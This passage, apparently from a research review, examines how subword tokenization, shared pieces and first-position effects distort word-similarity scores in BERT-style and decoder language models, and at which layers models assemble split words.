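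### Higher scores can hide a difference in meaning

Garí Soler and colleagues also used the Word-in-Context test, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They trained a classifier whose only input was the cosine between the two occurrences, so it could learn little more than a cut-off between "different" and "same". The classifier's 5,104 training pairs for BERT all consisted of single-piece words.

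With BERT's vectors, the classifier was correct on 70 percent of single-piece pairs and 75 percent of split pairs. The 75 percent figure is misleading because 269 of the 366 split pairs have the same meaning, so always answering "same" would be correct on 73 percent. The classifier got only 18 of the 97 split pairs with different meanings right. With equal numbers of same-meaning and different-meaning pairs, its accuracy on split pairs fell to 57 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Most split pairs had cosines above a cut-off learned from single-piece words, even when their meanings differed.

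With CharacterBERT's vectors, accuracy was 66 percent on the balanced split pairs and 67 percent on single-piece pairs, with similar cosine ranges for both. CharacterBERT's scores rose for split pairs in SPLIT-SIM but not here, so averaging is a more plausible cause here. Context changes the vector of each piece, and averaging may smooth out those changes. The longest-piece readout, which does not average, raised accuracy on the balanced split pairs from 58 to 65 percent in ELECTRA and from 57 to 60 percent in BERT, but did not help in XLNet.

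### Evidence from decoder models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison of single-piece, mixed and split pairs on decoder models (those with causal attention, such as GPT, Llama and Qwen), though several come close. Busigin and Pinter, for example, study only artificial splits and exclude words that the tokenizer already splits.

Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, computed cosines between 5,000 frequent nouns in eight decoder models. They averaged the pieces of split words, centred the vectors and left out the embedding layer because it tends to reflect the surface form of words. Their main results group words by frequency and semantic category, not by piece count. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, also averaged pieces, for nearly 10,000 words in ten models, five of them decoders. They do not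 report results for split words separately.

Two other studies offer evidence about how well models represent split words, but not about how high those words score for similarity. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) compares the sum of two pieces' vectors with the vector of the whole word. The match is closer for words that divide into meaningful parts than for other words, which fits the finding about intact roots. *ALEE* (2026) reports that embedding models perform worse in languages whose texts need more pieces, with correlations between −0.52 and −0.79. These correlations do not isolate the effect of splitting, because a high piece count can also result from poor tokenizer coverage of a language or from complex word structure.

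It is therefore an open question whether split pairs score higher in current decoder models. The low baseline similarity of many large models at the embedding layer suggests that the effect is small there, but it provides little evidence about higher layers.

### The first position in decoder models

The first position in the text also distorts similarity scores in decoder models. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) compared pairs of related words using the average over all positions. Nearly every pair, including random pairs, had a cosine of about 1.000 because one very large vector at the first position dominated the average whatever the word was. Leaving out that position solved the problem. Cárdenas Piepereit observed this in Qwen2 and Phi-3, but does not specify whether the words stood alone or how the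 analysis handled single-piece words.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain how such vectors arise in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. The piece at the first position can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same fixed transformation to it in every text. This pushes different pieces towards a common direction. An MLP in an early block then responds to that direction by adding extreme values in a few dimensions, which stay in the residual stream until a late block cancels them. In Llama 2 7B, these values appear in the second of 32 transformer blocks and disappear in the 31st. The embedding layer comes before all of these blocks, so it is unaffected.

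In the seven Llama and Qwen models that Sun and colleagues tested, more than 98 percent of vocabulary entries produced these values at the first position but rarely elsewhere. Because the same few dimensions dominate each time, the vectors of different pieces at that position have cosines close to 1 with one another.

This problem doesn't normally affect a word in the middle of a sentence, but it does affect a word presented alone, unless the model puts a special start token before it. The start token takes the first position, so the word avoids the problem as long as the researcher leaves that token out of the average. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* that Llama and Mistral use a start token and Qwen does not.

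Without the start token, the vector at the first position in Llama 3.1 8B converges to a fixed direction within two transformer blocks, whatever piece is there. In Mistral, removing the start token reduces the share of attention heads that give the first position more than 30 percent of their attention from 87 percent to 2 percent, averaged over layers. The first piece of a word presented alone may therefore be less affected in Mistral than in Llama.

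Without a start token, the problem depends on how many pieces a word has. A single-piece word consists only of the affected piece, while a split word also has at least one normal piece. With the mean readout, the large vector dominates and all pairs score close to 1. With the last-piece readout, two single-piece words still score close to 1, but two split words get ordinary scores. Single-piece words then score as more similar than split words, the opposite of the pattern in BERT.

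Leaving out the first position also affects words differently depending on how many pieces they have. It removes a single-piece word and leaves only the second piece of a two-piece word. This eliminates the influence of a shared first piece, but also any information that only that piece carried.

Centring can make the problem worse. Suppose the vector at the first position is 100 times as long as the others and nearly the same for every word. The mean readout gives it half as much weight in a two-piece word as in a single-piece word. If half the words in a list have one piece and half have two, the average vector lies midway between the two groups. Subtracting it leaves the vectors for single-piece words pointing one way and those for two-piece words pointing the opposite way. Regardless of meaning, two words then have a cosine close to 1 if their piece counts match and close to −1 if they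 differ.

Putting a short phrase before the word keeps it out of the first position. Tikhomirova and Wulff compared words presented alone with words in sentences, including the fixed question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?". They found that context also made all 58 of the word properties they studied, such as concreteness and emotional tone, easier for a linear probe to recover.

*One Word Is Not Enough* (Ranjan, 2025) found a similar benefit for similarity scores. Adding the prompt "Represent the semantic concept:" before each word raised the correlation between Qwen3-Embedding-8B's cosines and the human ratings in SimLex-999 from 0.286 to 0.567. A single space before the word alone raised it to 0.495. Ranjan suggests that the tokenizer includes the space in the piece, so the model looks up a different vector for the same word.

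## Do words that share a form but not a meaning score as similar?

Mostly indirect evidence suggests that words that share a form but not a meaning do score as similar. A direct test would compare cosines, layer by layer, between pairs of unrelated words that share exactly one subword and matched pairs that share none. No published study appears to have done this. Suitable pairs are hard to find, partly because words that share a subword tend to be related in meaning. *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?* (Haslett and Cai, 2025) found this tendency across 41 languages.

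Most of the evidence is indirect. Researchers have compared two meanings of one word, changed a word's subwords while barely changing its meaning, and forced two languages to share vocabulary entries. Some recent studies of languages other than English come closer to testing the question directly.

### One word with two meanings

The *bank* that lends money and the *bank* of a river share every subword, so they are the extreme case of words that share a form but not a meaning. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) used such words to study individual neurons. A neuron that responds to both meanings may seem to store two unrelated concepts when it is only responding to the word.

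They chose 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different senses from SemCor, a collection of English sentences in which people have labelled the sense of each word. They then made four kinds of sentence pairs, using either the same word or different words, with either the same meaning or different meanings. For each sentence, they recorded the activations of the neurons inside each MLP at the word's last piece, then computed the cosine between the activations for the two sentences in each pair.

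In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the same word with different meanings scored higher than different words with the same meaning. In the largest, Llama 2 70B, the first averaged 0.117 over all layers and the second averaged 0.076.

To compare the two influences, Ait Hou and Hwa define a lexical contribution ratio. Let $S_{wm}$ be the average cosine when the sentences share both word and meaning, $S_w$ when they share only the word, $S_m$ when they share only the meaning, and $S_0$ when they share neither. The ratio is

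$$R = \frac{S_w - S_m}{S_{wm} - S_0}.$$

It is above 0 when a shared word raises the score more than a shared meaning does. If sharing the word adds $f$ to the cosine, sharing the meaning adds $g$, and the two simply add up, then

$$R = \frac{f - g}{f + g},$$

and the word's share of the total is $(1 + R)/2$. In GPT-2, $R$ falls from 0.74 in the first of twelve blocks to 0.29 in the last. A shared word therefore starts out contributing more than six times as much as a shared meaning, and still contributes almost twice as much at the end.

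These shares depend on the two effects being additive. Ait Hou and Hwa report that the interaction between the effects is below 0.04 in every model. The Llama 2 70B averages imply that the whole range from $S_0$ to $S_{wm}$ is only about 0.09, so an interaction close to 0.04 would matter in that model. Ait Hou and Hwa also found usable synonyms for only 251 of the 407 words, although the other words behaved much the same on the comparisons that need no synonym.

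In every layer of GPT-2, fewer than 1 percent of MLP neurons separated the two senses, meaning that their average activations for each sense differed by more than two standard deviations.

### Does this effect come from the embeddings?

Ait Hou and Hwa write that the effect "is not merely inherited from token embeddings". Their criterion is that $R$ inside the model should exceed $R$ computed from the embeddings alone. Their own figures give this claim little support:

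| Model | Embedding layer | Block 1 | Block 6 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| BERT | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

BERT and ELECTRA fail the criterion from the first block. The decoder models and two smaller Pythia models pass it there, but only Llama 2 13B passes by more than about 0.03. Both GPT-2 models are already below their embedding values in the second block, and all the models in the table are far below theirs by the sixth. This is the pattern to expect if most of the overlap came from the embeddings and then faded.

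The criterion is also doubtful because $R$ measures slightly different things at the embedding layer and inside the model. At the embedding layer, both senses of *bank* have the same vector, so two uses of the word get the same score whether or not they share a meaning. $R$ then depends only on how much closer synonyms are than unrelated words. Inside the model, it also depends on how well the model separates the senses.

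The influence of word form fades unevenly across layers. In ELECTRA, $R$ reaches its minimum in the seventh block and rises back to 0.54 in the last. In Llama 2 13B, it drops to 0.26 by block 11 and rises back to 0.48 by block 21. A researcher who tests only the last layer could therefore see more influence of word form than one who tests a middle layer.

All these values come from MLP neurons, but similarity tests usually use the residual stream. Ait Hou and Hwa found the same order of the four conditions in attention head outputs. Since both kinds of output feed into the residual stream, the order probably holds there too, though the size of the gap may differ.

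They also tried to remove the effect by taking out the directions in which a word's activations differ from those of its synonyms. Taking out 20 such directions from GPT-2's 3,072 dimensions reduced the gap between $S_w$ and $S_m$ from 0.119 to 0.047, and taking out 50 reversed it. However, the accompanying figures show $S_w$ rising by 0.031 and $S_m$ falling by 0.116 with 50 directions removed, which would widen the gap rather than reverse it.

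### Changing the pieces but keeping the meaning

If shared subwords raise a word's similarity score, removing them should lower it even when the meaning hardly changes. The misspelling experiment by Matthews and colleagues can be read as a test of this. They took 68,725 words of more than three letters from Wikipedia text, replaced one random letter in each, and compared the original with the misspelling in the final layer, using the mean readout. The models were versions of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, XLNet and BLOOM.

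Cosine similarity was uninformative in BLOOM, the RoBERTa models and the smallest GPT-2, where it averaged close to 1 for words presented alone, however many pieces they had. Matthews and colleagues therefore also ranked the dimensions of each vector by value and correlated the rankings for each pair of vectors, which limits the influence of a few extreme dimensions. By this measure, single-piece words presented alone scored between 0.2 and 0.5 against their misspellings.

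Even with the same 100 words of text around both versions, single-piece words had an average similarity score of only about 0.5. Scores for words with the most pieces approached 1. Context clearly raised the scores in BERT and XLNet but had almost no effect in BLOOM, RoBERTa and the larger GPT-2 models.

A word with more pieces keeps a larger share of them when one letter changes, and this overlap, rather than the piece count itself, may be what protects the word. A single-piece word loses its only piece, and its misspelling usually has three or more new ones. In a six-piece word, the change may affect one piece and leave the other five unchanged.

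Under the averaging formula, either difference could produce the rise. Suppose a single-piece word becomes three new pieces, while a six-piece word keeps five and has its sixth replaced by two new ones. After centring, only shared pieces count, so the first pair scores 0 and the second 0.77. If neither word keeps any of its pieces, the pairs score 0.56 and 0.84 with BERT's embedding-layer baseline and no centring. Ranking the dimensions does not remove the common component that causes this rise.

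In the decoder models, GPT-2 and BLOOM, the surviving pieces before the changed letter also keep identical vectors at every layer, because both spellings begin with those pieces. This guarantees part of a long word's high score, whether or not the model recognizes the misspelling.

Matthews and colleagues group their results only by the original word's piece count, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations. It would help to compare words that start with the same number of pieces but keep different numbers of them after the change. Changing *contenders* to *contelders* left neither of BERT's two pieces intact, but changing the final *s* instead might leave *contender* whole.

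### Forcing two languages to share pieces

Misspelling a word changes several things at once. A cleaner method keeps the text and its split into subwords fixed and changes only which subwords share an embedding. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) used this method in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, training 24 small decoder models, each on English and one other language.

Many subwords occur in both languages of a pair. Some have the same meaning in both, such as *actor* in English and Spanish, but others don't, such as *pie*, which means "foot" in Spanish. Kallini and colleagues ranked these subwords by how similar their vectors were across the two languages in XLM-R, an existing multilingual model, and split the ranking into a similar half and a dissimilar half. They then trained four models for each language pair. The languages shared all the common subwords in the first model, only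 the similar half in the second, only the dissimilar half in the third, and none in the fourth. When a subword was not shared, each language had a separate entry and embedding for it.

They took the 500 most similar and 500 least similar pieces and, at layer 6 of 12 in the trained models, measured how close each piece's average vector in English was to its average vector in the other language. The table shows how much higher the similar pieces scored than the dissimilar ones, in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$). A negative number means the dissimilar pieces scored higher.

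| Language paired with English | All shared | Only similar shared | Only dissimilar shared | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2.13 | 4.16 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| German | 2.46 | 5.05 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| Turkish | 1.77 | 3.51 | −1.15 | 0.56 |
| Chinese | 1.36 | 2.64 | −1.35 | 0.47 |
| Arabic | 1.26 | 1.92 | −0.99 | 0.65 |
| Swahili | 1.71 | 2.57 | −1.64 | 0.66 |

When only dissimilar pieces are shared, they have a common embedding despite their different meanings, while the similar pieces have separate embeddings. In the four languages more distant from English, having a common embedding affected scores more than having a common meaning. In Spanish and German, the two sets scored about the same.

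Kallini and colleagues suggest that distant languages provide less context to counteract the misleading overlap. But sharing seems to have had an effect in Spanish and German too. Between the "none shared" and "only dissimilar shared" models, the intended change is that the dissimilar pieces gain a common embedding. For Spanish, the advantage of the similar pieces then drops from 1.03 to 0.04, and for German from 0.72 to 0.05. (Values of $d$ from different models are only roughly comparable, because the spread of the scores can differ.)

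Comparing models also reduces the risk of mistaking an effect of frequency for an effect of sharing. The dissimilar pieces are far more common than the similar ones. In the Turkish models, they make up 77 percent of the English training text and 43 percent of the Turkish, while the similar pieces make up 20 and 17 percent. A difference between the two sets within one model might therefore reflect frequency, but frequency alone doesn't explain why that difference changes when the same pieces become shared.

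Meaning still affects similarity scores when form is the same. In the models that share all common pieces, each of these pieces has one embedding for both languages, whether or not its meanings are similar, yet the pieces with similar meanings score much higher in every language. Sharing pieces with dissimilar meanings also did not make the models less useful. After training in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the English–Arabic model that shared only dissimilar pieces was 49 percent accurate in Arabic, while the model that shared none was 33 percent accurate, no better than guessing.

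### Words that share one of their pieces

In all the designs so far, the words share every piece or are versions of the same word. Haslett, Chan and Hsiao (2025) come closest to a direct test in *Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient*. They used pairs of related words from 17 languages, such as the French *aspirine* and *morphine*, which Llama 3 splits into *aspir* + *ine* and *morph* + *ine*. Of 16,736 pairs, 2,395 shared at least one Llama 3 piece. They left out English because only one or two of the 2,000 English pairs shared a piece.

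They put each word into the same short question about its meaning and ran Llama 3.1 8B on the question. For each pair of words, they averaged the cosines between every piece of one word and every piece of the other. They then subtracted the same average for the target word and an unrelated word, as a baseline. They used layer 12 of 32, where the scores best predicted how much faster people recognize a word after a related one.

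This measure has an advantage over the mean readout. In the simple model of pieces with a common component, the average of the separate cosines is

$$a + \frac{s(1-a)}{mn},$$

which is the numerator of the earlier formula without its denominator. If the words share nothing, the score is $a$ whatever their piece counts, so the count effect disappears.

Haslett and colleagues compared Llama's similarity scores with those from FastText. The correlation was 0.259 for pairs with no shared piece, but only 0.135 for pairs with a shared piece. It was lower mainly because, among pairs that FastText rated as dissimilar, Llama gave higher scores to those with a piece in common. Since FastText is itself sensitive to spelling, the comparison may understate how much shared pieces inflate Llama's scores.

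Two features of the design make the size of the effect uncertain. Pairs that share a piece nearly always consist of split words, which tend to be rarer, and the comparison does not match the two groups for piece count or frequency. Some of the drop in correlation could therefore reflect poorer vectors for rare words. The analysis also combines shared first pieces with shared last pieces. Haslett and colleagues argue that a shared piece's vectors would not trivially remain similar in later layers, since they change with context. This is true of *ine*, which follows different pieces in the two words. But a shared first piece follows identical text within each language, so its vector must be the same in both words, even at layer 12.

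A model can still distinguish words at later positions when they share a first piece. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tested pairs of concepts that begin with the same piece, including 37 pairs in each of its two larger models. Vectors taken after the first piece still contained information that distinguished the complete concepts. Whether a shared beginning inflates a similarity score therefore depends heavily on the readout.

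### Do shared pieces affect what models answer?

Haslett (2025), in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, used Chinese characters to test whether models ignore shared subwords when they use words. If they do, an inflated cosine matters less. Computers store most Chinese characters as three bytes, and tokenizers often split rare characters into pieces. GPT-4o's tokenizer gives the characters for "camel" and "tailbone" the same first piece, although their semantic radicals (the parts of a character that hint at its meaning) are "horse" and "bone".

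Haslett paired each character with four others of similar frequency, one for each combination of same or different first piece and same or different radical. The models rated the similarity of each pair's meanings from 1 to 5. With the radical and FastText similarity held constant, a shared first piece raised the rating by 0.59 points in GPT-4, 0.26 in GPT-4o and 0.74 in Llama 3.1 70B. FastText does not break up single characters, so its scores here do not depend on the characters' form.

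This is the best-controlled evidence that a shared piece can make meanings seem closer, but it comes from models' answers, and a model might give those answers without having similar vectors for the two characters. Relying on the shared piece may also be sensible, since the standard byte codes group characters by radical. In GPT-4o, characters with the same first piece have the same radical about 94 percent of the time.

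Haslett found a related effect in 12 European languages, including English. The models were given five words with the same grammatical ending and had to choose the odd one out. GPT-4's tokenizer splits the French words *portons*, *sortons* and *perdons* so that their last piece is *ons*, but the last piece of *entrons* is *rons*. GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose the fifth word 34 percent of the time when its last piece differed from that of the other four, compared with about 20 percent, or chance, when it matched. Llama 3.1 70B chose the word with the different piece 26 percent of the time. All five words had the same piece count and similar frequency, so neither can explain the difference.

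The *entrons* result also suggests that a common spelling has less influence when it does not appear as a common piece. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) offers some support, using invented Italian words for which a model has no stored meaning. People chose which of two such words seemed closer in meaning to a real word. FastText, which uses overlapping strings of letters, matched their choices 66 percent of the time. Five language models, each tested with two prompts, matched them between 49 and 59 percent of the time, and only one of the ten results was reliably above chance. Chen and colleagues suggest tokenization and gaps in the training data as possible reasons, but they did not vary which pieces the words shared.

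## How many layers does it take for pieces to become a word?

With the last-piece readout, pieces should distort similarity scores most in the layers before detokenization, the early-layer process that combines them into a word. The layer at which detokenization happens depends on the architecture and the number of pieces in the word, and for some words it fails.

### Evidence for word-level vectors

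In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split single-piece words into two to five random pieces, such as *cats* into *ca* + *ts*. At each layer of Llama 2 7B, they found the vocabulary entry whose embedding best matched the vector at the last piece. From about layer 8, the best match was usually the original word, and the share of words recovered this way peaked above 80 percent at layer 15.

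Words that the tokenizer already splits have no embedding to match. For these, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last-piece vector into a prompt to repeat a word and checked whether the model produced the whole word. Vectors from layers 5 to 7 worked for 64 percent of words. For 22.6 percent, no layer worked. The two tests differ, so the earlier peak for naturally split words doesn't mean that the model combines their pieces in earlier layers.

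They also tested whether a classifier could tell 10,000 split words from nonwords made by shuffling the same pieces. With the last piece's vector, accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers, then rose to 89 percent at layer 13. With the second-to-last piece's vector, it reached only 61 percent. The vectors therefore distinguish words from nonwords mainly once the word is complete.

Kaplan and colleagues propose that models combine pieces into a word in two steps. In layers 1 and 2, the last piece of a two-piece word attends to the first piece more strongly than a single-piece word attends to the word before it, but in most later layers it attends less strongly. MLPs then add vectors that match the whole word. When they removed these vectors from words such as *eat* + *ing*, the share of words they could recover fell from 85 to 18 percent. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs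 had little effect.

As the pieces combine, they become harder to identify. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes to predict the piece at a position and the pieces around it. Llama 2 7B splits *northeastern* into *n* + *ort* + *he* + *astern*. At the last piece of words split this way, the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding pieces dropped sharply in early layers. Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure and also found it in Llama 3 8B.

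These results suggest that the model removes much of a piece's embedding from the residual stream at the last position, though a linear probe can also fail because the information has changed form. Other positions don't show the same drop, so the mean readout still includes vectors that a probe can use to identify the pieces. Erasure may also be weak for many words. Feucht and colleagues recovered less than 2 percent of the split words in Wikipedia articles when they used erasure to find them.

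Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied how attention finds the pieces that belong together by examining only the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer, without running the model. For the piece *iens*, one attention head scores *sap*, as in *sapiens*, highest of the 50,257 vocabulary entries. The position vectors add a preference for nearby pieces. They note that this explains only part of detokenization, because it doesn't show how the model avoids merging a single-piece word with its neighbours.

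### Pairs that share a first or last piece

Busigin and Pinter wanted to know which components do the combining. They took 8,933 words that are single pieces in Llama 2 7B and split them artificially, so that each word had an intact version for comparison. Their measure of success, canonicity, is the cosine between the vector at the split word's last piece and the vector of the intact word, near the end of the model:

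$$c = \cos\left(h^{(30)}_{\text{split}},\; h^{(30)}_{\text{intact}}\right).$$

They number layers from 0, so layer 30 is the second to last of 32, and layer 1 is the second transformer block.

Canonicity is closely related to what the model predicts next. For the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's most likely next piece was the same as for the intact word in 78 percent of cases, compared with 24 percent for the lowest fifth.

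Busigin and Pinter then built more than 12,000 pairs in which one split succeeds, the other fails, and the two share a piece:

| Shared piece | Successful split | Failed split |
|---|---|---|
| First | *fo* + *lder* (0.94) | *fo* + *od* (0.51) |
| Last | *po* + *or* (0.91) | *err* + *or* (0.48) |

If two words share their last piece, they start with the same vector at the final position, and any later difference there must come from the first piece through attention. If they share their first piece, its vector is identical in both words, so the difference must start with the last piece.

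To find where the difference arises, Busigin and Pinter used activation patching. They ran the model on *po* + *or* and saved the output of one component at the last piece. They then ran it on *err* + *or*, replaced that component's output with the saved one, and let the model finish. If the component carries what identifies *poor*, the final vector should move towards that of *poor*. They report how much of the gap between the two runs the replacement closes:

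$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}},$$

where every $c$ is a cosine with the intact version of the successful word.

For pairs with the same last piece, replacing the attention output at layer 1 raised the average cosine from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 for the successful split. This closed 53 percent of the gap, more than replacing any other single component at any layer. Using the attention output from an unrelated word closed only 8 percent.

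For pairs with the same first piece, the same replacement closed just 1 percent of the gap, because the two words' attention outputs were already similar. Their average cosine was 0.95, compared with 0.74 for words with different first pieces. Replacing the output of the layer 1 MLP closed 53 percent. Attention therefore brings in information about the first piece, and the MLP combines it with information about the last piece.

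Attention also carries information between separate words, but this matters much less. Busigin and Pinter repeated the attention experiment with two-word sequences such as *the cat* and *a cat*. Under a measure that works for both cases, the replacement closed 6 percent of the gap for these sequences, compared with 51 percent for split words.

Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLP as retrieving the word from a stored lexicon, but Busigin and Pinter disagree. When they multiplied the layer 1 MLP's output by factors from 0 to 4, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at a factor of 1, then declined. They argue that retrieval would have produced a sudden jump. But scaling the output tests how later layers respond to it, not how the MLP produced it, so retrieval remains possible. If Kaplan and colleagues are right, words missing from the lexicon may never get a word-level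 vector, which could explain some of the 22.6 percent.

### Depth depends on how the model encodes position

Busigin and Pinter extended the experiment to twelve decoder models. To measure depth, they used pairs that differ only in the first piece and replaced the whole residual stream at the last piece, one layer at a time. The table shows the first layer at which the replacement closed at least 80 percent of the gap.

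| Position encoding | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | GPT-J, three Pythia models, Llama 2, Gemma 2 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | Two GPT-2 models, GPT-Neo, two OPT models | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

Busigin and Pinter put the number of layers needed for pieces to become a word at 1 to 5 with rotary encoding and 5 to 10 with learned absolute positions. Rotary encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares, so their match depends on the distance between their positions. ALiBi also uses distance, lowering attention scores in proportion to it. Models with learned positions instead add a stored vector for each position to the embeddings.

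None of the other properties they examined, including model size, depth, tokenizer and training data, separates the two groups. For example, GPT-J and GPT-Neo have the same tokenizer and training data, but for two-piece words GPT-J reaches the threshold at layer 1 and GPT-Neo at layer 5. GPT-J's larger size is unlikely to explain the difference, because the smallest Pythia model is smaller than GPT-Neo but reaches the threshold earlier, at layer 3.

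In the two GPT-2 models, replacing the residual stream at layer 1 closes only about 2 percent of the gap, compared with 52 to 83 percent in the rotary models. Busigin and Pinter suggest that attention can pick out the preceding piece in one step if it has direct access to distance. A model with learned positions must first compute the distance from two separate position vectors. They have not tested this explanation. It is compatible with Kamoda and colleagues' findings, since a general preference for nearby pieces may not be precise enough to single out the preceding one.

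Longer words need more layers, but each additional piece adds fewer. In Llama 2 7B, two-piece words reach the threshold at layer 2, three-piece words at layer 5 and six-piece words at layer 6. The layer also depends on how far the differing piece is from the last piece. Two three-piece words that differ only in the middle piece reach the threshold at layer 3.

A word's middle pieces help pass information along. Busigin and Pinter replaced the vectors at all the middle positions of a successful split with those from a failed split that had the same middle pieces. At layer 2, this reduced canonicity by up to 9 percent in three-piece words and 21 percent in five-piece words. The middle positions must therefore have carried information about the first piece.

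### The threshold comes before the finished word

A replacement that closes 80 percent of the gap at layer 2 shows that the last position then holds enough information for later layers to produce the word, but not that the vector there already resembles the word. The vectors written by the three most important attention heads at layer 1 have an average cosine of only 0.053 with the intact word's embedding. Kaplan and colleagues looked for a direct match with that embedding in the same model and rarely found one before layer 8.

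A similarity test needs the finished vector, so the layers in the table are better read as a minimum. The cosine between split and intact words also becomes a better guide to the model's behaviour in later layers. In all twelve models, its correlation with the agreement between next-piece predictions rises until near the last layer.

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to assume one depth for all rotary models. The researchers split quiz questions into single characters and checked, at each layer, whether the original pieces were among the five vocabulary entries that best matched the vector at any position. Gemma 2 9B recovered most pieces in early layers and peaked at about 96 percent. Llama 3.2 3B recovered about a quarter in early layers and many more in the middle and late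 layers, peaking between 56 and 71 percent depending on the question set. Qwen2.5 7B peaked at 51 to 55 percent. Cutting words into random fragments instead of characters gave similar results for each model.

Early layers matter even when most words become recognizable only in later layers. When Yang and colleagues blocked attention between characters of the same original piece in the first five layers, word recovery fell in all three models. In Llama, removing the words recovered early greatly reduced accuracy on the questions, while removing those recovered late had little effect. A model may therefore have the information it needs well before a comparison with embeddings can detect the word.

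### When the pieces do not combine

Some splits never produce the intended word. When Llama 2 7B receives *advanced* as *ad* + *vanced*, it predicts continuations such as *technology*, much as it does for the intact word. But when the split is *advance* + *d*, its predictions include *raft* and *iet*, which would complete *draft* and *diet*, as if *d* were the start of a new word.

Other words have the same problem. *Sh* + *own* has a canonicity of 0.96, but *show* + *n* has only 0.29, and one of the model's top predictions after it is *ights*, as in *nights*. The failed cuts follow the structure of the words better than the successful ones. Hofmann and colleagues found that cuts that follow word structure helped BERT, but they trained the model on them first. Llama's tokenizer keeps *advanced* and *shown* whole, so the model probably had little chance to learn what the last letter means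 as a separate piece.

Busigin and Pinter could predict these failures from early layers. They took the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, and averaged the last piece's vectors in each group. Their probe scores a new split by how far its vector lies along the line from the low-canonicity average to the high-canonicity one.

They measured the probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random successful split higher than a random failed one. Guessing would give 0.5. At layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, the AUROC was 0.94 for words presented alone and 0.97 for words in sentences. Across the twelve models, each at its own threshold layer, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for words alone and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

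Leaving out the middle 60 percent of splits makes the task easier. The probe may also have learned which last pieces tend to fail. Busigin and Pinter kept all splits of a word together when they divided the data into training and test sets, but different words ending in the same piece could appear in both. Learning these pieces is unlikely to fully explain the probe's performance, which rises until about the threshold layer even though the last piece is already identifiable at the embedding layer.

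### What a similarity score compares at each depth

Until a model combines a word's pieces, a similarity test that reads each word at its last piece compares pieces rather than whole words. This stage is short in Llama 2 7B. In the larger of the two GPT-2 models, it can last until about layer 7 for two-piece words and layer 17 for four-piece words. A result from layer 5 can therefore mean different things in different models.

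The same applies to studies that track a property through the layers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) represents split words by their last piece at every layer, because earlier work suggests that this piece carries word-level meaning. That is reasonable in the middle layers but not in the first few. Its summary of small decoder models also averages GPT-2 with Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, which both use rotary encoding. In the early layers, that average may combine two models that have already assembled most split words with one, GPT-2, that has not.

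Detokenization would also explain why split words start behind single-piece words in BERT and then catch up, but Busigin and Pinter tested no models with two-way attention like BERT's.

Once attention has run, shared first pieces can affect the last-piece readout. At layer 1, attention adds nearly the same vector to the last position of both words (cosine 0.95). This should raise their similarity score, at least until the MLPs have combined that vector with the two different last pieces. Nobody appears to have measured the size of the increase, and the attention output is only one part of the residual stream.

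In later layers, the readout compares words only if the model has assembled both from their pieces. A low cosine between *err* + *or* and *mistake* might mean that the model doesn't represent the two meanings as similar, or that it never assembled *error*. A researcher can't tell which from the cosine alone. For artificial splits, a researcher can check canonicity and leave out the words that fail.

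Using later layers helps less with the mean readout, because causal attention prevents the first piece's vector from taking in the rest of the word. The average can still become more word-like in later layers. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* tests sums of piece vectors, which have the same direction as their means. In Llama 3, these sums match the intact words well in the middle layers if the model processes the pieces together, but if it processes them separately, they match only moderately at the embedding layer and hardly at all after it. The study rotates one set of vectors to fit the other before comparing them, so a good match doesn't guarantee a high cosine without that step.

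### Words that the tokenizer already splits

Busigin and Pinter excluded naturally split words because these have no intact version to compare against. This seriously limits how well their findings apply to similarity tests, where the split words are usually rare words, names and technical terms.

The results for artificial splits could overstate or understate how often natural splits fail. *Advanced* is a common word, so the model has had many chances to learn its meaning, but the split *advance* + *d* rarely if ever appears in training. A rare word appears less often, but nearly always with the same split. Natural splits could therefore fail less often than artificial ones because the split is familiar, or more often because the model has had fewer chances to learn the word.

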